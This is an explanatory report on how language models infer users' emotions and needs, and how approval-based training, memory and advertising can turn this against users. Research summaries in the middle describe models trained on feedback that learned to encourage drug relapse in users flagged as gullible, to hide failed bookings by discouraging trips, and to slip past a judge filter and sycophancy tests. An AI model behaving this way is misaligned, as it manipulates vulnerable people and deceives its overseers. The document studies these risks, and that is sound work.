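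Many studies insert a statement such as "I don't have much money" into a prompt and train a probe to detect it. Holmov and colleagues built probes this way. On Llama, the probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 at recovering what the model had inferred from natural conversations, where chance was about 0.34. A probe that works well on declared traits may therefore reveal little about what a model infers from a real user.

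### How inferences change replies

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that these inferences affect replies. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its reply less accurate or is bad for the user. The researchers gave models personal questions, many from people asking whether they had behaved badly, and asked the models for their three best guesses about the user. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers.

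They then had models score each message for needs such as emotional support or information, and trained probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models. The probes predicted emotional support best, explaining 91% of the variation in its scores on the larger model. When the researchers strengthened the direction for a user who wants support or validation, the replies became more validating. Strengthening the directions for practical help or information made the replies less validating. The effects on factual questions were weaker and less consistent.

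Cheng and colleagues caution that the directions might capture features of language that merely accompany these needs, rather than a unique internal state. The inferred need may also be wrong. For 48 questions worded to seek validation indirectly, people expected emotional support or reassurance 94% of the time when the question went to another person, but only 58% when it went to an AI. The researchers argue that models learn from human conversation to treat such questions as requests for support, and then do the same with users who wanted an honest assessment.

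Small cues can also change a model's replies. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) examines how recommendations change when a user mentions Kwanzaa, uses the slang "no cap" or asks about playground games. Removing the model's matching internal direction suppressed the change, but only in some models and for some traits.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined this behavior with a tool that translates activations into readable text. Its descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The tool often gets details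 wrong, so the team looked for other evidence, and found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

A model's written reasoning seldom reveals this kind of influence. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude models who the user was and found small changes in behaviour when the user was a well-known AI researcher. Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, but it mentioned recognising the user in its reasoning in under 1% of trials. A narrower comparison across 24 models found similar shifts in most. The researchers did not find the changes obviously harmful in the situations they tested.

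Models therefore infer users' traits and needs, and these inferences shape what they write. None of this work shows a deployed system using an inference to exploit anyone. In most of the experiments, researchers changed the model's activations or supplied the user's identity. A more validating reply can also be kind as well as manipulative. To find exploitation, researchers would need to examine how a product uses its inferences and whether the user ends up worse off.

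### Memory across conversations

Activations last only while the model is processing a conversation. ChatGPT and several other assistants also have a memory feature that keeps information for later conversations. In ChatGPT, the model writes a short note about the user, which the product stores for the model to use later. Unlike an activation, the note is in plain language, so the user can read, correct or delete it, and the company can read it too. Inferences that stay inside the model are harder for users to see, though researchers have built tools that display some of them.

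ChatGPT saves most of its memories about users without an explicit request. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT data that 80 people had requested under European privacy law and donated. The data contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the participants, and only 4% of these followed an explicit request, which the researchers detected by looking for words such as "remember" or "store". They may have missed requests in other wording, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.6%, among 7,051 memory updates.

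OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tells users that they control what it remembers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* argues that the low share of memories saved at users' request contradicts that promise. Dash and colleagues are more careful and note that OpenAI's documentation also says ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. The conflict is clearer for sensitive information, which OpenAI says ChatGPT should not save unless asked. Health information appeared in the saved memories of 35% of the participants.

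Dash and colleagues found that 52% of the ChatGPT memories they studied contained psychological information, a broad category that includes goals, beliefs and intentions as well as emotions. One memory records that the user fears failure, particularly about major career decisions. The percentage is approximate because another language model, GPT-4o, classified the memories. The researchers also found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. But a memory that was accurate when ChatGPT wrote it can later become misleading. If someone was afraid of failing during one bad month, ChatGPT may still have that fear stored a year later, which makes a temporary vulnerability look lasting.

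Stored notes can also make a model more agreeable. Researchers at MIT collected two weeks of everyday conversations between people and a language model, then tested five models with that history available. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that the history made four of the five more agreeable when responding to requests for personal advice. A condensed profile of the user in the model's memory had the greatest effect. When explaining politics, a model mirrored the user's beliefs more only if it could accurately infer them from the conversation.

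## How training for approval can produce exploitation

Whether a chatbot tells a user what it has inferred they want to hear depends largely on what its developer rewards during training. If the developer rewards replies that get a thumbs up, a reply can earn the reward by solving the user's problem, but also by flattering the user, hiding a mistake or encouraging something the user already half wants to do. A thumbs up counts the same in each case, so training makes any of these behaviors more common if users like it.

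In reward hacking, a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. When the reward comes from a person, it depends partly on that person's feelings and beliefs, so the model can raise its score by influencing them. Sycophancy is the best-known result and is often mild.

Developers have mostly collected feedback from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. User feedback is attractive because it is free and satisfied users are good for business, but it is also easier for a model to exploit. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. It can learn a good deal about a user, however, from their messages and stored profile. Users also give misleading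 ratings because they like agreement, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything the chatbot did.

### The first demonstration

Williams and colleagues were the first to show that this kind of training can teach a model to single out vulnerable users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that had already had safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all of the test conversations. They then repeated four steps until the ratings stopped improving:

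1. The model talks to a batch of 160 simulated users.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

The team did this in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
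|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a temptation, such as drugs, gambling or theft | Support for giving in | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the failure | Claim success, or put the user off booking |
| Advice on risky actions | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the risks |
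| Politics | A user's question reveals their political views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model described this as a kind of loan and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. The team found similar changes in three Gemma 2 models. The largest has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Llama's 8 billion.

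These behaviours are manipulation in different senses. In the therapy and politics settings, the model mostly told users what they already wanted to hear, which is severe sycophancy. In the booking setting, it deceived them. The advice on risky actions comes closest to manipulation as most people understand it, because the users were undecided and the model's selective account made them more likely to go ahead.

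In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people who want to quit drinking would give a chatbot a low rating for offering them an excuse to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed exploitable and non-exploitable users in the therapy setting. Notes at the start of each conversation, standing in for the chatbot's memory, described the exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while behaving well with everyone else.

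In one pair of conversations, a restaurant owner sent the same message to a version of the model trained with 10% exploitable users. He had been off methamphetamine for three days, was exhausted, and asked whether to take a small amount to get through the week. The model told him to take it when he was described in the notes as tending to treat the therapist's words as absolute truth, but warned him against a relapse when he was described as open to other ways of managing stress.

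The notes made it easy for the model to identify who could be exploited. In follow-up experiments, with half of the users exploitable, the team tried other cues. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, red or blue, and the model learned to target the exploitable group even faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more cautious at first. Another version had no notes, only faint hints in the user's message. The model struggled to tell the groups apart from a single message, but succeeded when the conversation had two turns.

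In the hardest version, both groups of users sent identical opening messages, so only their later replies could reveal which group they belonged to. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

### When targeting pays

A 20% error rate is affordable when half of all users are exploitable, but not when 2% are. A simple calculation, offered here as an illustration and not taken from the experiments, explains why. Let *v* be the share of users who are exploitable. The model correctly spots a fraction *t* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everyone else. It tries to exploit each user it flags. Suppose that each success gains one unit of approval and each mistake loses one, because a user who wanted honest advice is annoyed. Targeting then pays when:

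**v·t > (1 − v)·f**

If 2% of 10,000 users are exploitable, a model that identifies 80% of those 200 gains 160 units. It loses one unit for each of the other 9,800 users it wrongly flags, so it has a net gain only if it flags fewer than 160 of them, or about 1.6%. With a false-flag rate of 1%, it loses 98 units, for a net gain of 62. With a rate of 5%, it loses 490, for a net loss of 330, which is worse than the result of leaving everyone alone.

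Exploiting all 10,000 users would gain 200 units of reward and lose 9,800, so a model that cannot tell users apart gets more reward by behaving well, at least while exploitable users are a minority. Better cue reading makes exploitation more rewarding because the model can target only the users who are exploitable.

The rates from the hardest version of the experiment, 75% and 20%, would produce a net gain only if more than about 21% of users were exploitable. Williams and colleagues expected the rates to change with the mix of users, since a model that is unsure about a user does better by assuming the user is in the majority.

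The result depends heavily on the assumption that a success raises the reward as much as a mistake lowers it. If a success raised the reward five times as much as a mistake lowered it, the model could wrongly flag about 8% of ordinary users and still gain reward overall. A wrong guess lowers the reward more when the model encourages a relapse than when it sends a badly timed sales message, because someone who is trying to recover is much more likely to give a thumbs down. The inequality omits the harm to the exploited user because the reward does not measure it.

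### Fixes that backfired and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two main ways of preventing the behaviour. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training, which had little effect even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

The team also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In conversations about therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that got through.

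In the booking setting, filtering made the problem harder to see. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, since the user would eventually discover the failure. Instead it learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, so that the user would give up on the booking and never learn that it had failed. The judge let many of these conversations through, even though it could see the failed booking attempts and its instructions named hiding an error as an example of deception.

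Standard safety tests mostly missed the changes. One sycophancy test pairs a quiz question with a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, to see whether the model agrees. In another, the model gives feedback on a poem or an argument that the user claims to like or to have written. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference. Such tests contain no hint that the user is gullible, so they never trigger the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but left the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations largely intact, which could give a developer false confidence.

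The model's written reasoning was not much more help. When the team asked the version trained with 10% exploitable users to write out its motives before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In the restaurant owner's case, it also wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs so that he would keep coming back. That statement may not show its real motive, because the prompt pressed the model very hard to explain its motives, and Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

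In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) later trained a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on simulated users who asked whether a delusional idea was true, such as that new streetlights were watching them. A summary of past conversations hinted at whether the user trusted AI. For example, one user had let an assistant grade her students' papers unchecked, while another verified what it told them. The reward favoured agreement with trusting users and sensible answers for sceptical ones. The model learned to do both, as the reward was designed to make it do. More usefully, the study found that the model's reasoning rarely mentioned why it corrected some users and not others.

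Biddulph and Carroll then left the model unchanged and had another AI system repeatedly rewrite the model's instructions to earn the same reward. The resulting instructions described the strategy in plain language, and deleting those passages reduced the behaviour.

### The objection that nobody was real

In the original training, a language model simulated all the users, another program generated their histories, and the researchers' prompts determined what the users would like. The scenarios were also artificial in that the booking tool always failed and users who took a harmful risk went on to have a good experience. A critic can fairly object that the model learned to exploit unrealistic versions of people.

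Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated feedback does not represent most users, but argue that the 2% result requires only a small minority to react in roughly this way. They say repeating the study with real people would be costly and ethically difficult. They also cite a study from the same period by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human evaluators' feedback led models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

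This is a good answer to the objection that exploitable users don't exist. It is weaker evidence of how often the behaviour would arise in a real product, where ratings are rarer and noisier and developers combine several rewards.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) independently repeated part of the work with a wider range of models. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half of the simulated users were exploitable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

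The effect of model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in advice (0.81) and politics (0.72). In the therapy setting, the model was told that it was a therapist and given an explicit description of the user's weaknesses. In the advice setting, the model had to detect that a message sounded as if its writer wanted approval. One such message came from a 23-year-old who hoped to work in fashion and was considering smoking to stay thin. A trained Llama model replied that it would be foolish not to try.

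To find out which differences mattered, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Giving the model a therapist's role alone removed the link between size and exploitation, but the results roughly matched those from therapy talk only after the researchers also made the two groups' messages similar in style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone. This fits the inequality, in which reading cues more accurately increases the gain from exploitation. The models were all small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the largest ones.

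Safety training offered some protection in therapy talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of their size showed little or no exploitation. However, the models' behaviour before the approval training did not reliably predict which would become exploitative, and six of the seven safety tests checked were also poor predictors. The seventh, a sycophancy test, predicted exploitation well in the advice setting (a correlation of −0.87, so less sycophantic models exploited less) but not in therapy talk.

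Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a reply could earn approval harmlessly, for instance by asking the user a question. Rewarding approval can therefore lead to exploitation, but it doesn't have to. Like the earlier experiments, this one used a language model to play the users. The model's ratings agreed poorly with those of a second model in the same role.

### What real users' reactions taught a model

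Researchers at Meta trained a model on real users' reactions and tested it on the public (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose the heart as a training signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained one model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions to reward a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

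In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving the heart reward a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%. A larger weight raised it by 28%, from roughly 0.10% of messages to 0.13%. The model's tone became more cheerful, and the increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and by 16% with the larger one. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness as maintained, which seems inconsistent with the 16% drop.

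The model also began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, because users often give a heart to a friendly farewell. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the larger weight, which sometimes said it turn after turn. Some companion apps instead use emotional appeals to stop people from leaving. Rewarding hearts and rewarding longer conversations can evidently push a model in opposite directions, and neither reward depends on whether the user ought to stay.

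Han and colleagues answer part of the objection about simulation by showing that real reactions, though sparse and noisy, were enough to change a model's manner, especially in emotional conversations. The reward also tended to penalise justified refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. But a cheerful tone is much less serious than encouraging someone to take drugs, and the study did not examine whether the model treated vulnerable users differently.

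### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

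OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

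OpenAI's checks missed the problem largely because they, like the training, relied on users' approval. Before the release, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked measures such as their ratings and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it, but ratings are a poor test of a model that has just learned to please the people who give them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy that could have supported their concerns. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

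OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and outsiders can't check how much the thumbs-up reward contributed relative to the other changes. The account also doesn't mention the model singling out particular users. Everyone could see the flattery, which is probably why OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A model that behaved badly with only 2% of people would have drawn far fewer complaints, and its average ratings might have looked excellent.

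### Training for warmth

Sycophancy can also increase without any reward for approval. Many developers want their chatbots to seem friendly, and the simplest way to do this is to train them on friendly examples. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the University of Oxford tested what else this training changes. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies.

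The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, with an error rate 7.43 percentage points higher on average. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, the gap widened to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, but the gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

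The warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models', and when the user also expressed an emotion, it was 12.1 points higher. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

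Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the training had not simply damaged them. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in errors. In the most convincing check, the researchers trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these made about as many errors as the original models or fewer.

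The most likely explanation is that warmth and accuracy often conflict in human writing. People soften hard truths for a friend who is struggling, and a model that learns to sound like a friend may pick up that habit. Annotators who prefer warm replies to correct ones could strengthen the habit, but this experiment used no ratings.

A sad user thus got worse information from a model that nobody had trained to take advantage of sadness. The training did not reward the model for the user's reaction, so this is not exploitation. But a developer who starts with a warm model and then rewards it for winning approval may strengthen an existing tendency. How often this matters in practice is uncertain. Few people say they are sad, ask a factual question and suggest a wrong answer all at once, and most of the tests had clear right answers, unlike the personal advice many people seek from chatbots.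 The researchers did find early signs that warm models also agree too readily with people who ask for personal advice.

A system prompt can produce a similar effect without retraining. When Ibrahim and colleagues used one to instruct three of the original models to be warm, accuracy also fell, though the drop was smaller and less consistent. When the question contained a wrong belief, one model's accuracy fell by as much as 14 points.

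## How advertisers and fraudsters can redirect an emotionally skilled assistant

Someone outside a conversation can turn an assistant's emotional skill against the person in it without retraining the assistant. A company can sell advertising around the conversations in which people describe their lives, and a criminal can have an assistant write messages that win a stranger's trust.

### The Facebook document of 2017

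Companies were interested in selling access to people's moods well before chatbots. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document covering 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand. The document described how Facebook could tell from their posts and photos when they felt anxious, stupid or "a failure", and offered advertisers a way to find the moments when young people needed a confidence boost.

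Facebook denied that the analysis was for targeting ads. It said an Australian researcher had analyzed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

The document is good evidence that Facebook thought it could estimate teenagers' moods and saw commercial value in doing so. It doesn't show that any teenager received an ad because they felt worthless. Facebook had to infer moods from posts and pictures, whereas people often tell a chatbot how they feel and why.

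### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT. The most capable models are very expensive to run, and Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company expected "low billions" of dollars in ad revenue that year. Later in January, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies to warn that advertising could exploit the emotional bonds people form with chatbots, and that companies should not use people's private worries to target ads.

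OpenAI began its first tests of ads in ChatGPT on 9 February, with adults in the United States on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Advertisers would see only totals, such as the number of clicks, not people's conversations. OpenAI also said it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be, or near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

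Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the tests began and explained why in the New York Times. She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no agenda of its own. She worried that advertising based on that record could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent, though she did not argue that advertising is wrong in itself.

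Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but thought later ones might not, because a company that depends on advertising has a growing incentive to override its own rules. She compared this to Facebook, which weakened its early promises about users' control of their data. She suggested alternatives, such as having businesses that profit from AI subsidise free access for others, or giving an independent body binding power over how a company uses conversations.

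An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that people consult chatbots privately, often when they are about to make a decision, so an ad beside personal advice is likely to influence them more than the same ad in a social media feed. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements. People may also learn to ignore ads under a chatbot's answers, as many have learned to ignore banner ads on websites.

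The financial incentive has grown. By 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers. The company said that its measures of trust had stayed strong throughout, and in March it had also pointed to how rarely people dismissed ads. These are the company's own figures, and a low dismissal rate would not reveal exploitation, because someone may welcome an ad that reaches them at a weak moment.

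### How the rules changed

The changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) shows that in April, within two months of launch, the company stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. In July it clarified which health and financial products advertisers could promote, and in August it allowed ads for legal services in the United States.

OpenAI now approves some American advertisers, case by case, to promote products including personal loans, credit cards, health insurance and dietary supplements. It still forbids ads for debt settlement, diet pills, dating apps, gambling, and health products that exploit distress or body image.

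Separate rules control which conversations may carry ads. The 20 November version excludes conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, significant mental distress, grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. OpenAI describes this version as a clarification of existing policy. A passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily rule out ads, so a user who asks for a film to watch and mentions that nobody has called all week might still see them.

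So far, this record only partly supports Hitzig. The ban on ads near health and financial advice did not last long, but OpenAI has kept the protection for people in distress and described it in more detail. That protection depends on software recognising distress, which is harder in a personal conversation than in a list of search terms. The trade publication AdExchanger made a similar point at launch, saying that it is harder to advertise safely around sensitive topics in chatbots than in traditional search.

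To keep ads away from lonely people, OpenAI has to detect loneliness. An exploitative seller would want the same detector to target lonely people's conversations. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has used it this way, but the barrier is company policy rather than a lack of technical ability.

Few outsiders have measured how well the exclusions work. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States in July and got ads on 26% of them, and on 28.69% of those in its healthcare category. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* cautions that these were commercial queries about healthcare, not personal conversations about illness, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules. To test the exclusions, someone would have to hold conversations that sound like those of distressed users and count the ads.

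### How ChatGPT selects an ad

In October 2026 OpenAI described the system that chooses the ads. It is separate from the model that writes the answers, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) sets out roughly these steps:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find ads that might match.
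2. A language model trained for the task interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Further checks assess whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user, while filters apply the advertiser's targeting, OpenAI's policies and the campaign's budget.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check can remove an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

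The second step matters most for emotional cues. Osmundson (2026) notes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that older search advertising matched keywords, while this model interprets what the person is trying to do over several turns of conversation. A model that can follow a person's intentions across a conversation can probably follow their mood too.

Advertisers have less direct control than they do in a keyword system. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* explains that they supply "context hints" describing conversations where their product might be relevant, but a hint doesn't guarantee the ad will appear there. When OpenAI opened ad buying to more businesses in May, it said its own system controlled all delivery decisions. OpenAI therefore has a large part in deciding whom an ad reaches, even when the advertiser has chosen the product and message.

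The auction is a "relevance-weighted, second-price" auction. In this kind of auction, the system usually multiplies each advertiser's bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's result. If a grocery service bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.8, and a subscription service bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, the grocery service wins by 2.4 to 2.0. It pays $2.50 per click, because $2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0.

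Suppose, as an illustration, that lonely people are twice as likely to click on the subscription, and that the system has learned to predict this from how they write. If the relevance score includes predicted clicks, the subscription's score for these users doubles to 0.8, and it wins by 4.0 to 2.4. Lonely users then see it more often, although no one at OpenAI or the subscription company asked to target them.

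Whether this happens in ChatGPT is unknown. OpenAI says it selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and in most campaigns advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for results such as purchases, so a similar incentive exists. The exclusion rules should prevent the clearest cases but would do less about milder states, such as boredom or self-doubt, which the policy does not name.

The matching also currently seems too crude for anything very subtle. SE Ranking judged about one ad in seven to be unrelated to its prompt, and Search Engine Land reports that the share was over half in the Relationships category. One prompt about dating apps produced an ad for a clothing and lifestyle retailer. But we can tell little from individual prompts about what the system could learn from months of someone's conversations.

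### Past chats and uploaded contact details

Published accounts conflict on whether those earlier conversations affect the ads. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported at the end of August that ChatGPT's memories of a user were not yet used to choose ads, and that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before personalising their ads.

According to OpenAI's current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system can use past chats and memory if a user has turned on both ad personalisation and the relevant memory setting. If personalisation is off, it uses the current chat and basic information such as general location and language. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Pogorelec's article appeared on the day OpenAI opened ad buying to businesses across Europe, so it probably described the European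 version.

Memory weakens the protection for sensitive conversations. OpenAI's rules keep ads out of a chat about loneliness, and the company states on its help page that advertisers never receive sensitive information. Neither protection clearly prevents the system from using what it learned in that chat to choose an ad in a later one about holidays. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in about half of the ChatGPT memories they studied, so the system would often have such information to use. Restricting which memories the ad system can read would close this gap more directly than restricting where ads appear.

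Cox (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, reported in October that anyone could target ads at ChatGPT users by uploading their phone numbers or email addresses. Cox acknowledges that this is normal in online advertising, but few users probably realise it happens. It also lets advertisers get around the limits on emotional targeting, because an advertiser that already has a list of recently divorced people doesn't need ChatGPT to identify them.

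OpenAI's terms for its ad-writing tools forbid advertisers from using them to infer or imply access to private information about a user. An ad should not, for instance, begin by mentioning the reader's divorce. This restriction makes advertising less intrusive, but it can also hide why the ad appeared. Susser and colleagues describe hidden targeting of a weak moment as manipulation.

### When the ad can talk back

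The ads described so far appear below an answer and do not influence it. On 16 September OpenAI began testing a format that comes closer to redirecting an assistant. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser.

An agent of this kind can respond to hesitation as a salesperson would. If a customer says that money is tight, the agent might suggest a cheaper product or try to talk the customer out of the worry. The customer knows that a business is behind the conversation, unlike participants in trials where researchers give a model a covert goal, but that doesn't reveal what instructions the business has given the agent.

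OpenAI can also automatically change an ad's headline to make it more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). If the company ever tailored these changes to individual users, two people could see different appeals from the same advertiser, and an outside investigator would find it much harder to work out why.

### Meta's use of AI chats

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses conversations with its AI to choose ads on its social media platforms. It announced this policy in October 2025 and began applying it in December. It covers text and voice conversations but excludes users in the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026).

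Meta says it will not use conversations about sensitive topics such as health, sexual orientation and political views to target ads. According to the paper, it is unclear how Meta will identify these topics. The boundaries are especially uncertain for emotions. A conversation about depression is clearly about health, but one about a breakup or a quiet weekend may not be, even though it can reveal when someone is easy to influence.

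Meta's approach also separates the ad from the conversation that prompted it. A person who told Meta AI about a breakup on Monday and sees an ad on Instagram on Thursday has much less reason to connect the two than someone who sees an ad under a chatbot's answer.

### No public evidence of targeting by emotion

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI assistant selects ads according to a user's emotional state. Evidence so far shows that companies use the content of conversations, that some use past conversations, and that their models can often detect feelings. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Brookings researchers Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examined who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Their work helps show whether some groups see more ads than others, but a person's group is a poor guide to how they feel at a given moment.

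The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because companies hold nearly all the relevant records. An advertiser that receives only total clicks could not tell whether most of them came from people who were feeling low. To test whether mood affects the ads, a researcher could create pairs of accounts that differ only in the mood of their earlier conversations, then use both to ask the assistant for the same product advice. If the ads differed consistently, mood or something closely connected with it would be the likely reason.

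### Romance scams

The evidence for fraud is more direct. In a threat intelligence report published in August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot that helped people run romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude, Anthropic's model, as a "high EQ model" (one with high emotional intelligence). It helped users write fluent, flattering messages to targets in countries including the United States, Japan and South Korea, in languages the users did not speak well.

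The 10,000 people are users of the bot, not victims, and the report does not establish how much money they took. But it does show that criminals regard emotional skill as a selling point, and why such misuse is hard to spot. In one example, a user uploaded a photograph of a man in a tie and asked how best to compliment him. Someone with an innocent crush might ask the same question.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues tested how well a language model can do the work of romance baiting, a scam in which the fraudster builds an intimate relationship by text over several weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Criminal organisations often force trafficked people to write the messages. The researchers interviewed five victims and 145 people with inside knowledge of these operations. They concluded that the operations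 already used language models widely, and that 87% of the labour consisted of routine conversational tasks that a model could take over.

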